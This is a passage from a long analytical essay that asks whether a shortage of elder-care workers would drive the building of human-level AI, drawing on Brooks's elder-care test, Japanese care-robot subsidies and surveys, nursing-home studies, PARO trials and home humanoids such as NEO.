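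Different people have supplied different steps of the argument. In one of Kruel's four group interviews, Paul Cohen came close to the second step. He said that specialisation is easy for machines and generality is hard, so a narrow area of science should be easier to automate than the common sense a home-help robot will need. John Laird of the University of Michigan has spent decades on Soar, a program meant to have most of the mental capabilities of a person. Benefunder's profile of his research, *Using the computational structure of our mind to build general intelligent systems*, mentions more independence for the elderly and cheaper home care among the benefits such systems might bring. Colin Angle, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, gave the first step as a reason for building robots at all. In an interview reproduced in Swell AI's *Transcript for Colin Angle*, he said that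 too few people are "young enough and spry enough" to care for the growing number of old people. Neither Laird, Angle nor anyone in Kruel's group interviews said that the need for home care would decide whether human-level AI is built.

### The geriatric robot

A robot that looks after old people features prominently in *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer. The book is about a ten-year Japanese programme to build computers that could reason and understand language. The programme's planners had listed coping with an ageing society among their aims. Feigenbaum and McCorduck imagined a "geriatric robot" that would bathe and feed its owners and wheel them out into the sun. Its best quality would be listening. It would ask for the same stories again, learn which ones were the favourites and never tire of them,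 and it would not be waiting for an inheritance. They granted that people ought to do all this, but wrote that "humans grow bored, get greedy, want variety".

Feigenbaum and McCorduck complained that people make impatient carers. Their complaint would stand even if there were plenty of carers, so it is not yet an argument from a shortage.

Weizenbaum attacked the passage that October in The New York Review of Books. He objected that someone would have to program the robot to lie systematically, by telling old people that it enjoyed their stories. He also called the computer "a solution looking for problems" and argued that if patients prefer a computer to a doctor, somebody should first find out what is going wrong between patients and doctors and try to fix it.

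Weizenbaum also noticed that the robot mattered little to the book's case for public spending. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted the United States to answer Japan with a programme on the scale of the moon landing. They quoted a Pentagon official who would fund one if somebody thought of a good defence application, and insisted that there were other compelling reasons too. Weizenbaum found only defence reasons in the remaining forty pages. In 1983, care of the elderly was an attractive example of what the machines might do, but military use was the motive most likely to raise the money.

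Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, has spent much of her career responding to this kind of hope, usually with later machines in mind. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had written that when the robot asks for a story again, "it means it". In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, Turkle (2007) described machines that present themselves as having feelings and needs, and worried that people increasingly behave as though it no longer matters whether an emotion is authentic. In an essay for Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), she wrote that a listener has to imagine being the other person, attend to their body, tone and silences, and bring some concern and experience of their own. By that standard, even a very patient geriatric robot would not be listening.

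But she also called a robot that shares information "an excellent project". She objected to machines as companions, and that objection does not apply to a machine that only helps someone out of a chair.

### Brooks's elder care worker

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory who founded iRobot with Angle and Helen Greiner, made that distinction himself. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, Brooks (2018) wanted a harder test of machine intelligence than Turing's, on which he thought "stupid chat bots" had done well. He proposed two jobs as tests. One was planning a hospital's dialysis ward as if nobody had ever built one, and the other was caring for an ageing man, whom he named Rodney, in the man's own home for ten or twenty years. He wanted this "elder care worker" to give physical help, and said he was not talking about companionship.

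Brooks's essay tests the second step of the argument by spelling out what a carer does. He did not argue that the need for carers would lead anyone to build human-level AI. He wrote that he could equally well have chosen other occupations, because most are just as subtle.

The robot first has to know who everyone is. It must distinguish family from friends, regular tradespeople from one-time visitors, and a delivery driver from someone it should not let in. It has to do this even without a clear view of a face. If someone goes into a crowded room and a person in similar clothes comes out a minute later, the robot should be able to guess that they are the same person. It also has to remember what it has learned. Brooks complained that his bank's cash machine had asked him at every visit for thirty years whether he wanted to use Spanish, and he did not want to live with a robot like that.

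The robot also has to keep track of what other people know. When Rodney's daughter arrives, it might whisper to her that he is cranky today and that a medicine may be the cause. To do this well, it needs some idea of what she has already heard, what she ought to hear, and whether her information is out of date. What each person knows and ought to hear also changes over the years. The grandchild the robot first met as a baby may become a doctor, and as Rodney declines, the robot may have to start taking its main instructions from someone else.

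Rodney's speech will also get worse. Early on he may speak clearly enough for an ordinary voice assistant, but later he will forget nouns and describe things instead of naming them. Brooks thought the robot would have to learn Rodney's own habits of speech, because even many recordings of other old people would probably not be enough. Even "the red thing over there" is difficult for a robot to interpret, because the light a camera receives from a red object changes with the lighting. People correct for this without noticing, but image-recognition systems in 2018 did so badly.

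The physical work grows too. At first the robot picks things up from the floor, where it has to treat a used tissue differently from a sock, and reaches for things on high shelves. Later it cooks and judges what Rodney should eat. It follows him into the bathroom, at first to give advice and eventually to hold him up and perhaps wipe him. Lifting him is hard because he is fragile and unsteady and may be confused. Talking normally makes lifting easier, but it helps less as his language fails, and the robot will have to decide in a fraction of a second how to move without hurting or frightening him. It should not do everything for him, because he needs to stay active, so it has to judge when urging him to do something himself is good for him and when it is unkind.

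In Brooks's last example, the robot helps Rodney out of bed and notices that his pyjamas are wet. Rodney asks it not to tell his children or his doctor. Brooks expected early robots to handle such requests by fixed rules, which would sometimes seem inhuman. He thought people would expect a robot with human intelligence to decide more carefully and to explain how it had weighed the reasons on each side.

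Narrow devices could do much of the work on this list, sometimes with a human helper. For each duty, the table separates that part from the part that seems to need a more general machine.

| Duty | What a narrow device could do | What seems to need generality |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising people | A door camera matches known faces | Judging whether an unexpected visitor has a good reason to be there |
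| Knowing who knows what | A shared log records meals, medicines and falls | Choosing what to tell the daughter, and how |
| Following failing speech | A recogniser adapts to one person's voice | Working out a missing word from the room and the day's events |
| Housework and meals | A vacuum cleans the floor, and a service delivers meals | Sorting unfamiliar clutter, or noticing that he has stopped eating |
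| Lifting | A hoist raises him while a helper steadies him | Responding when he panics or shifts his weight |
| Using the bathroom | Rails, a washing toilet and a fall alarm | Knowing when to advise, when to hold him and when to leave |
| Keeping him active | A timer reminds him to exercise | Telling tiredness from low spirits |
| Keeping a secret | A fixed rule reports certain symptoms | Weighing his privacy against his health in a new case |

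Brooks was right that the whole job needs something close to general intelligence. The right-hand column is mostly about understanding people, and it is hard to see how anyone could write a separate program for each new situation. But a family may not need one machine to do the whole job. Helping someone get in and out of bed is one of the most valuable duties on Brooks's list, and also one of the more specialised. He observed that people often have to leave home once they can no longer do this alone, and that help twice a day might put off the move for years.

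A robot could do everything in the table without being able to do everything people do, such as prove theorems or run a company. Home health aide is only one of the 22 occupations in Nilsson's sample. Brooks would reply that anything able to manage Rodney's family for twenty years would be generally competent enough to learn many other jobs. That seems likely for office work but less likely for roofing.

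### Whether demand decides what people invent

The last step of the argument assumes that if people need a machine strongly enough, someone will build it. Economists call this view demand-pull. It holds that buyers' needs largely determine which technologies people develop, because inventors and investors pursue what they expect to sell. The opposite view, technology-push, holds that new scientific and technical possibilities determine this, and that inventors then look for uses. Weizenbaum was complaining about technology-push when he remarked on a solution looking for problems.

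Jacob Schmookler gave the classic evidence for demand-pull in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He compared American patents with investment in industries such as the railways, and found that patenting tended to rise and fall after investment did. If inventions had mainly caused the investment, the patents should have come first. More recently, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in *Demographics and Automation* (2018) that countries whose workforces were ageing faster had adopted more industrial robots, which replace the middle-aged workers who do much of the work in factories. A shortage of workers can therefore lead firms to adopt machines. But these robots were mostly fixed arms repeating a few movements, so their success doesn't show that a shortage would also lead to general-purpose machines.

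David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg published the best-known criticism of demand-pull in 1979, after reviewing the studies usually cited for it. They argued that many of these studies confused demand with need. To an economist, demand is what buyers will pay for at a given price. Needs are nearly unlimited, so a researcher can find one behind any successful invention, but that need doesn't explain why the invention came when it did or why so many other needs went unmet. Rosenberg had already made a related point about supply. People had always wanted cures for infectious disease, and would have paid for them, but effective treatments had to wait for bacteriology.

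Care of the elderly fits Rosenberg's point well. Frail people needed help getting out of bed in 1983, as they do now, but the need did not produce a geriatric robot then because nobody knew how to build one. Demand had more influence over which feasible devices companies improved.

People can also want care without wanting a general machine. Rodney's children want him clean, fed and safe, and will buy whatever achieves that at a price they can afford. They can't buy a machine that doesn't exist, and a company that hopes to sell them one may first have to pay for decades of research. Demand-pull works most smoothly when each improvement earns enough to pay for the next. This could happen with care robots if the early, rigid versions that Brooks described were useful enough to sell. But the general abilities could equally come from research that other customers pay for. Language models have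 since learned to do much of the talking and planning on his list, and the demand that funded them was largely for chatbots and help with office work. If that continues, general AI may be used in home care without having been built for that purpose.

### How many carers, and at what price

The shortage in the first step is real, though its size depends on the assumptions used. In *Who Cares?* (2020), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated that its members had about five long-term care workers for every 100 people aged 65 or over. To keep that ratio until 2040, they would need 13.5 million more workers, an increase of about 60 per cent. Japan's health ministry said in 2024 that the country would need about 2.72 million care workers in the 2040 financial year, about 570,000 more than it had in 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of home health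 and personal care aides will grow by 17 per cent, or about 740,000 jobs, between 2024 and 2034.

The American figure is a forecast of how many people will have the jobs, based on the assumption that employers will manage to fill them. The OECD and Japanese figures are estimates of how many workers the countries would need to maintain or reach a certain level of care. There would be a shortage only if too few people wanted the work at the pay on offer. None of the figures shows that people could not do the work.

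A simple calculation shows when a family would prefer a robot. Suppose that:

- the robot costs $60,000, lasts five years and is then worth nothing
- repairs, software, electricity and insurance cost $6,000 a year
- the family pays no interest and receives no subsidy
- each hour the robot works replaces one hour of paid care, with nobody supervising
- paid care costs $34 an hour, about the median American price for a home health aide in a 2024 survey by the care company CareScout.

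The first two figures are guesses, since nobody sells a robot that meets Brooks's specification. The purchase price spread over five years is $12,000 a year, and running costs bring the total to $18,000. That would pay for about 529 hours of care a year at $34 an hour, or just over 10 hours a week. A family that would otherwise pay for more care than that saves money by buying the robot.

The result depends heavily on how much work the robot replaces. If a person has to spend 15 minutes checking or correcting each hour of its work, the saving falls to $25.50 an hour and the family breaks even at about 13.6 hours a week. Under the same assumptions, a robot that replaced 20 hours of care a week without supervision would be worth up to about $147,000, while one that replaced five hours would be worth only about $14,000. A narrow device therefore has to be cheap, and the best economic argument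 for generality is that a machine that can do more kinds of tasks replaces more hours.

Development costs have little effect on the break-even point if enough people buy the robot. Fifty billion dollars of research, spread over five million robots, would add $10,000 to the price of each and raise the break-even point to a little over 11 hours a week. The harder problem is finding someone to risk the fifty billion before anyone knows whether the robot will work.

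The sum leaves out unpaid relatives, who do most of the world's elder care. If a daughter stops work to look after her father, replacing her with a robot doesn't save the family any money on care, although it may let her earn a salary again, and both of them may prefer it. Poorer families depend most on unpaid help and could least afford a robot, so they might buy fewer robots than they need unless a government paid for them.

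### What else could fill the gap

The argument may fail Weizenbaum's condition, because people have at least two other obvious ways to meet the need. One is to pay carers more. The OECD found that long-term care workers earned a median of about €9 an hour, against €14 for hospital workers in broadly similar occupations, so it isn't surprising that many leave. Higher pay would attract more carers and keep them longer. Somebody would have to fund it, though, and it would also make robots more attractive. If the price of care rose from $34 to $45 an hour, the robot in the calculation above would break even at under eight hours a week. But a country that can afford a robot for every frail person can probably afford to pay carers better, so the choice depends partly on what kind of care its people want.

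The other is migration. Turkle's *Alone Together* (2011) describes how the Japanese realised, some twenty-five years earlier, that they would not have enough young people to care for the old, and decided to build robots rather than have foreigners do the work. On this account, the robots were a response to a preference against immigration as well as to a shortage of carers. Japan later partly changed course, admitting care workers from Indonesia from 2008 and opening a wider visa route in 2019. Britain opened its skilled-worker visa to care workers in 2022, and vacancies fell as recruits arrived, but the government closed the route to new applicants from abroad in 2025. Migration can evidently fill a gap quickly when a government allows it. It is less convincing as a permanent answer, because the countries the carers leave are also ageing and will need their own carers.

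Narrow devices can also do some of the work if people simplify the home, which starts out more like McCarthy's dirt strip with cows on it than a cleared runway. A family can replace the bath with a level shower, put a hoist over the bed, install a stairlift and pay someone to visit for two hours a day to do the rest. This would not give Rodney everything on Brooks's list, and it leaves him alone at three in the morning, when a general robot would be worth most. But it removes many of the hours that a general robot would have to replace to pay for itself. Together with better pay and some migration, this makes the second step the weakest in the argument. Brooks showed that a machine would have to be general to do the whole job, but he did not show that one machine has to do all of it.

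### Whether care requires a person

The last objection would apply even to a robot that was cheap, safe and as capable as Brooks wanted. *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), by Robert and Linda Sparrow, argued that old people need company and the knowledge that someone cares about them, and that a robot can provide these only by deceiving them. The Sparrows also expected robots to reduce human contact, which many old people already have too little of.

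One reply is that robot care should be compared with the care people actually get. A hurried stranger who comes for fifteen minutes may not provide much affection either, and some people would rather have nobody see them on the toilet. Feigenbaum and McCorduck cited English studies in which many patients were more comfortable, and more candid, with a computer terminal than with a doctor who seemed to disapprove of them. Someone ashamed of wet pyjamas might well prefer a robot, provided it did not tell their children.

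The reply is good for washing and lifting, but weaker for the rest of the job, because Brooks's helper does more than physical work. It lives with Rodney for years, encourages him, explains his moods to his daughter and keeps some of his secrets. Brooks wrote that people will have to like such machines before they let them into their lives. Turkle's question about whether the robot means what it says therefore still applies, even though Brooks had set companionship aside.

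Supporters also hope that robots will do the lifting and cleaning so that people have more time to talk. Turkle had reason to doubt it. In *Alone Together* she recalls a study of a sociable robot in a nursing home very short of resources. The management decided that the study could not continue because the residents paid too little attention to the robot, and the residents also lost the people who had come with it. AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of artificial intelligence, asked more generally whether these technologies serve mainly to "discharge us of our responsibilities towards people in need".

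The break-even sum gives some support to that worry. The family saves money only because a paid carer stops coming. The sum includes the carer's visits only as a cost, though for someone who lives alone, the carer who washes her in the morning may be the only person she speaks to that day. A family or a government could spend the savings on company, but then the robot would no longer pay for itself, and they would need a reason other than money to want it.

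## What care robots have done in practice (2000–2026)

Japan is the best place to check whether the need for care has led anyone to build general machines. Almost three in ten Japanese people are 65 or over, and care employers have about twice the national average number of vacancies per applicant. Japan has also made robots for decades. Since 2000 a national insurance scheme has paid for long-term care, so people who need help usually have some money to spend on it. The government has also subsidised care robots directly.

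### What Japan paid for

*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the subsidies began. In April 2013 two ministries chose particular tasks, such as moving someone from a bed to a wheelchair, and started paying companies to develop devices for them. From 2015 some prefectures also helped nursing homes buy the devices. In 2017 they usually paid half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. The terms have since become more generous. Under a supplementary budget of 22 billion yen, the state and the prefectures pay four-fifths of the cost and the buyer pays the rest, according to the health ministry's June 2026 slides on care technology policy, *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について*.

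Nearly all this money goes to single-purpose devices. The ministry supports 16 kinds of care technology, each defined by a job, such as predicting when someone will need the toilet, helping with baths or keeping care records. A machine that did whatever a household asked would not fit any of them. The subsidies are therefore much better evidence of how much nursing homes want narrow devices than of how much anyone would pay for a general one.

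Japan has funded a few more ambitious machines. In 2015 the research institute Riken showed Robear, a 140-kilogram robot with a bear's face that could lift a person in its arms, but it never went on sale. Engineers at Waseda University are developing a humanoid called AIREC, which has rolled a man onto his side in demonstrations. In early 2025 its lead researcher hoped that nursing homes could use it from about 2030, at a price of at least 10 million yen. A government programme called Moonshot funds the work. *Robots and the future of elderly care*, by Sinolytics, puts the programme's total budget at $440 million up to 2050, for ageing and other social problems. The need for care has therefore led Japan to fund some research on general machines, but the research has not yet produced one that a nursing home can buy.

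### What nursing homes use

The health ministry sent questionnaires to 19,606 care providers in late 2025, and 6,875 replied. It reported the results in *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026). The table gives the survey's figures for physical devices and sensors. "Residential" includes short stays and group homes, and the last column covers every kind of provider that had bought the device.

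| Device | Residential providers with it | Home-visit providers with it | Average price of one | Buyers who have stopped using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring sensors | 47.2% | 3.1% | ¥254,000 | 1.8% |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% | 2.2% | ¥3,318,000 | 2.7% |
| Transfer aids (lifting) | 15.8% | 2.4% | ¥570,000 | 18.7% |
| Mobility aids | 4.4% | 0.3% | ¥518,000 | 11.8% |
| Communication devices | 2.9% | 0.7% | ¥394,000 | 18.8% |
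| Toileting aids | 2.2% | 0.3% | ¥418,000 | 12.8% |

By far the most common device is a sensor that warns staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls. Japanese officials count it as a robot if it senses something, makes a decision and acts on it, but such a device is very different from Feigenbaum and McCorduck's geriatric robot. Use is growing quickly. In the 2022 financial year, only 30 per cent of residential providers had monitoring sensors.

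Care workers who visit people at home hardly use any of these devices. After more than a decade of subsidies, Japan's care robots are still mostly in institutions. Brooks set his test in a man's own home partly because homes are less orderly than institutions. A lifting machine is also much easier to pay for when it serves sixty residents in one building than when it serves one person.

The devices have saved some labour. In a trial at 38 facilities, monitoring sensors cut the time each night worker spent on direct care and rounds by an average of 17 minutes, about 3.5 per cent of an eight-hour shift. The government wants to save 20 per cent of working time by 2040. In the 2025 survey, 40 per cent of providers using sensors had replaced fixed night rounds with visits to residents who seemed to need one, but only 3.3 per cent had reduced night staff numbers.

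The law also limits how far a Japanese home can cut staff, normally requiring one care worker or nurse for every three residents. Since 2024 the ministry has let one type of home have 0.9 staff for every three residents if it uses several technologies and can show that care has not suffered. The ministry's staffing data for the 2024 financial year include only eight facilities using this exemption. If many homes had machines that could replace carers, more of them would probably apply.

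### The nursing home studies

Most debate about robots and jobs concerns factories. Karen Eggleston of Stanford and her colleagues produced some of the first evidence on services, using a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes. Of those homes, 26 per cent had at least one robot.

Homes with robots had 3 to 8 per cent more staff than similar homes without them, but this comparison can't show whether the robots caused the difference. A home may buy robots because it can't recruit, while a well-managed home may be good at both buying equipment and keeping staff. Eggleston and colleagues therefore needed an instrumental variable, something that affected how many robots a home bought but had no other connection with its staffing. They used the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise, which ranged from none to slightly more than one per nursing home. They first estimated how much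 a prefecture's plan raised the chance that a home there had a robot, then checked whether homes that were more likely to have one for this reason also had more staff.

The method works only if the plans affected staffing solely through robots. A prefecture that worried about its care homes might have subsidised robots and also helped with recruitment. The researchers found that prefectures with and without robot subsidies had similar labour markets, and they adjusted for other subsidies, local unemployment and how hard nearby managers said it was to hire. These checks make the assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

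By this method's estimates, robots increased the number of care workers by about 28 per cent and nurses by 39 per cent. All the increase was in "non-regular" staff, who have temporary or flexible contracts and often work part-time. Robots also made managers about 26 percentage points less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. The researchers measured staff in logarithms and read the differences as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. For non-regular care workers the difference was 1.06, which they describe as roughly a doubling. The exact conversion is *e*^1.06, or 2.9, nearly a tripling. A few bed sensors seem unlikely to triple a home's part-time staff. The survey also lacked data on hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers would seem to have grown. The study is good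 evidence that the robots of 2017 did not eliminate jobs, but much weaker evidence that they created many.

The study first appeared in January 2021 as a working paper, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka's *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*. That version also reported that robots lowered regular nurses' monthly wages, which the researchers thought was consistent with lighter work. The 2026 version's abstract does not mention this finding. If the finding is right, nurses may have funded part of the improvement through lower wages.

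The same group later followed homes from 2020 to 2022. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) again found more employment and better retention in homes that adopted robots. Carers there moved some of their effort to "human touch" tasks, and residents had fewer pressure ulcers and spent less time under restraint. This partly answers the fear that robots would reduce human contact. However, the later study shows only correlations, and better-run homes may simply be more likely both to adopt robots and to have these outcomes. The researchers' brief for the Cato Institute also reports that robots used to help residents move about were associated with more falls.

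### Wright's seven months in a care home

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home before, during and after a trial of three robots (Wright and Danely, *Relatives and Robots*). Hug lifted residents from a bed or chair as they leaned on it. PARO, a furry robotic baby seal, responds to sound and touch. Pepper, a humanoid on wheels, led exercise sessions.

At the home, a resident who could not stand needed lifting about eight times a day, and 86 per cent of the staff complained of back pain. But Hug was slow to wheel from room to room and suited only a minority of the residents. Staff soon went back to lifting by hand, which they could do quickly and while talking to the person.

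PARO was more popular at first, though it caused unexpected work. One resident repeatedly tried to remove its fur, and another became so attached to it that she would not eat or go to bed without it, so staff had to keep watch. Pepper was supposed to free a carer from running the afternoon exercises, but a carer had to set it up and stand next to it copying its movements, because the residents did not follow the robot by themselves. It also knew only a few routines, and people got bored with them.

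"The care robots themselves required care," Wright wrote in a passage reprinted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* Somebody had to move them, clean them, start them up, explain them again to the residents, watch them in use and put them away. In the end, the home did not keep the robots. *Two-Year Use of Care Robot Zora in Dutch Nursing Homes* (Huisman and Kort, 2019) reports similar complaints about a small entertainment robot at 15 locations, including how long it took to start.

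Wright and Eggleston's team mostly studied different machines, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. The surveys mainly cover monitoring sensors, whereas Wright observed a lifting robot, a companion robot and a robot that led exercises. The ministry's figures are consistent with both accounts. Nearly one in five buyers has stopped using transfer aids and communication devices, while fewer than one in fifty has stopped using sensors. A sensor stays under the mattress and needs little attention, but when a robot approaches a person, someone has to manage the encounter.

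Buyers who like transfer aids value them more for making the work less taxing than for saving time. In the ministry's survey, 84 per cent said the devices had reduced physical or mental strain on staff, but only 39 per cent said work had become more efficient. Reducing back injuries is valuable and may help a home keep its carers, but the home still has to employ those carers.

Wright (2019), in *Robots vs migrants?*, also questioned whether Japan has to choose between robots and foreign workers, and homes there have since used both. *2025年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (溝川, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of the Japanese special nursing homes surveyed in late 2025 employed foreign staff. Even so, 64 per cent of the homes surveyed were short of workers, by an average of 5.5 people each.

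### A trial of the robotic seal

Wright's account of PARO comes from one home, so controlled trials are a useful check. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* involved 85 older people with dementia in six group homes. The researchers randomly assigned each home to offer PARO sessions once or three times a week for a month, without a health professional leading them. They used a standard questionnaire to measure the residents' symptoms, such as agitation, and how much these burdened the carers.

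The burden on carers was 3.29 points lower with three sessions a week than with one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26, *p* = 0.030). Symptoms were 1.98 points milder, but the confidence interval ran from a 4.10-point improvement to a slight worsening, so the result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). The questionnaire's burden scale usually has a maximum of 60 points, so the benefit to carers was fairly small. Differences between the homes could also have produced much of that benefit, as there were only six. The trial can't show whether the seal is better than no seal or a toy, because every home used PARO.

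An Australian team led by Wendy Moyle had tested that in 2017, with 415 residents of 28 care homes. Some residents had PARO, others had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest had only their usual care. People looked at and talked to the working seal more than the switched-off one, but the three groups did not differ on the main questionnaire for agitation. Much of PARO's appeal may therefore come from being soft and pleasant to hold. It may also engage residents more than some animals do. In a small New Zealand trial summarised in the review *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, residents touched and talked to PARO more than they did a resident dog.

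PARO has been on sale since the mid-2000s and is probably the most successful companion robot for old people. It can't speak, fetch anything or understand what anyone says to it. People with dementia can benefit from a companion with almost no general intelligence. This is encouraging for them, but it isn't a reason to build a more intelligent companion.

### Humanoids for the home

Since 2025, companies have begun selling something closer to the helper Brooks described. The best known is NEO, made by the Norwegian-American company 1X. TIME named it one of the year's best inventions in October, in *1X Neo* (2026). In July, Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that it costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and that the first American homes should receive it at the end of 2026.

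At that monthly rate, NEO would have to replace only a little paid elder care to break even. A year's subscription costs $5,988, which buys 176 hours of care at $34 an hour, or about three and a half hours a week. A family would save money if NEO reliably replaced more than that.

NEO does not yet work reliably by itself. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it in October 2025, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did, and the robot took about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as working under an operator in a headset. 1X plans for the robot to do simple chores alone and for its staff to take over the ones NEO has not learned. The company argues that it needs recordings from real homes to teach NEO to do more.

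Remote operation changes the economics of a care robot because a person must still be paid to do the work. If an operator cost 1X $15 an hour, a monthly fee of $499 would cover 33 hours, or less than eight hours a week, and leave nothing to pay for the robot. This makes commercial sense only if operators soon become unnecessary for most tasks or if the company can hire them where wages are low. The second option would resemble labour migration, except that the workers would not need visas. Workers in Manila already monitor shelf-stocking robots in Japanese convenience stores and take control when something goes wrong. A country could import care in the same way, using fairly simple robots without human-level AI.

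Mielnik points out that operators also raise privacy concerns. These are more serious in care than in housework. Someone who would prefer a robot's help in the bathroom because no person would see them loses that privacy if a stranger is watching through the robot's cameras.

Other makers are at an earlier stage. The newsletter summary *Media Monitor* (2026) reported in October that Tuesday Labs of New York was taking $200 deposits for Voxel, a two-legged home robot with a projected price of $20,000. It will tidy rooms, fetch things, water plants and tell people where it last saw their keys, but it still needs a major redesign and will not arrive before 2028. The Chinese company Unitree lists its H2 humanoid at $29,900 and has released a film of a newer model lifting a car off a trapped person. The film does not show whether a person was controlling the robot. Tesla has started making production-quality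 units of its humanoid, Optimus, in California.

Few humanoids of any kind do regular work. Alex Zhou, who founded the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 of them worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports this estimate and adds that customers bought most of the rest for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which has sold humanoids to warehouses for longer than almost anyone, had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots in that time. It has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, but the buyer is a related party and the robots will not ship until 2027.

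Some companies name elder care as a market. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said at Davos in January 2026 that there were not enough young people to look after the old and that many people would want a robot to help with their parents. The Chinese firm Fourier presented its GR-3 humanoid as a "care-bot" in 2025, and the Australian firm Andromeda makes Abi, a humanoid that talks to care home residents. Asia Times reports that China is expanding the market for care robots with cheaper, mass-produced machines. But so far, companies mostly offer robots for tidying, fetching and conversation. In 2025, 1X would not let its NEO robot handle anything hot, heavy or sharp, which ruled out lifting a person and most cooking.

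### Brooks against the humanoids

Brooks became one of the sharpest critics of these robots. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that their makers were collecting the wrong data. Many makers hope that a robot will learn to use its hands from enough video of people using theirs. But people depend heavily on touch, Brooks wrote, with about 17,000 touch receptors in each hand, and video doesn't record what those receptors detect. He thought the successes with language and images had misled people, because engineers had spent decades learning to capture those kinds of data and had no comparable tradition for touch.

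His other objection concerned safety. A walking robot stays upright by constantly adding energy to correct its balance, and it releases that energy when it falls. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions makes its mass eight times greater, and so too its energy of motion at a given speed. Brooks advised people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking robot, which is impractical for someone who needs help getting out of the bath. He expected there to be many successful "humanoids" in fifteen years, but thought most would have wheels and specialised hands. Brooks has a commercial interest here because he co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, but his argument does not depend on it.

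The makers answer that homes have stairs, door handles and cupboards built for human bodies, so a robot with a similar body can use them without anyone rebuilding the house. 1X has also tried to meet both of Brooks's objections in NEO's design. The robot weighs only about 30 kilograms, and motors pull its joints with tendons, which makes it gentler in a collision. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that NEO's newest hands can sense touch and control their force, but that good hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can do everyday chores.

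This is a reasonable answer for dishes. With touch sensors, each session under an operator can record forces as well as pictures, which is the kind of data Brooks said was missing. For care, though, the light body that makes NEO safer may make it less useful. A 30-kilogram robot would struggle to steady an 80-kilogram man who starts to fall, however sensitive its hands are. A heavier robot could hold him up but would hurt him more if it fell too.

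### Machines that only talk

Care robots have improved much faster at conversation than at lifting. When SoftBank's Pepper led exercises in Japanese homes, it could only follow scripts. Even so, *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (World Economic Forum, 2018) quotes an 84-year-old woman who thought such robots could be conversation partners for people living alone. Language models can now hold open-ended conversations, and companies have put them into products for older people. ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a talking tabletop device that starts conversations and reminds its owner to drink water or take medicine. South Korean local governments have given thousands of talking dolls called Hyodol to old people who live alone, and newer versions use a language model.

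New York State's Office for the Aging began giving out ElliQ, a talking companion robot, in 2022, and a year later reported that loneliness had fallen by 95 per cent among users. The figure came from users' own reports, with no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how much the device helped. People who agree to live with a talking robot may also be unusually keen on it. ElliQ converses much better than Pepper, but Turkle's objection to artificial listeners still applies.

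These companions have some of the generality that Brooks wanted because their makers adapted general-purpose models that others had developed. None of the companions can help anyone to the toilet, and clever conversation does not make up for that.

### Which parts of the care argument survive

The argument began with a shortage of carers, and the Japanese evidence supports that premise. Most special nursing homes in Japan say they need more staff, even with sensors, subsidies and foreign workers.

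The argument's second step, that only a machine of roughly human generality could do the whole job of home care, also looks stronger than it did in theory. Japan's narrow devices have made work easier and helped care homes keep their staff, but they have rarely replaced a carer. The work still left to carers is largely what Brooks listed. But a care home that needs 40 carers can be much better off with devices that help it keep all 40, even if no device could do one carer's job.

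Nobody has been able to sell families a general machine, so whether they would pay for one remains untested. Price is an obstacle even for simple devices. Among Japanese providers with no care technology, 68 per cent told the ministry that the purchase cost was a reason. Outright refusal seems to matter less. According to *Over 80% of Japanese Would Welcome Robot Caregivers*, only 14.7 per cent of respondents to one survey opposed robot care. But the headline exaggerates their enthusiasm, since just 13.1 per cent actively wanted it, while most would accept it if someone recommended it.

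This record most weakens the last step of the argument. If need were enough to produce a general machine, Japan should have one by now, or at least be closer than anyone else. Instead, its funding produced sensors, lifts and a research prototype. The humanoids now on sale come mainly from companies that hope to sell to households and factories of every kind, with old people as one group of customers among many. Japan never offered a large enough reward for a general machine, and a subsidy of a few thousand dollars for a lift doesn't show what a country would pay for a robot that could do everything. But a severe shortage did not lead even Japan to offer such a reward.

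This weakens care as a motive for building human-level AI, and therefore as a reason to predict that someone will build it. It weakens care as a justification much less. A woman who lies awake at night because nobody can help her to the bathroom would have just as good a reason to want the machine if its makers had designed it for warehouse work.

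## The reasons given by founders of AI companies (2010–2026)

A few small companies set out to build human-level AI while Japan was deciding which lifts and sensors to subsidise. The companies' founders gave many reasons, but care of the elderly was not prominent among them.

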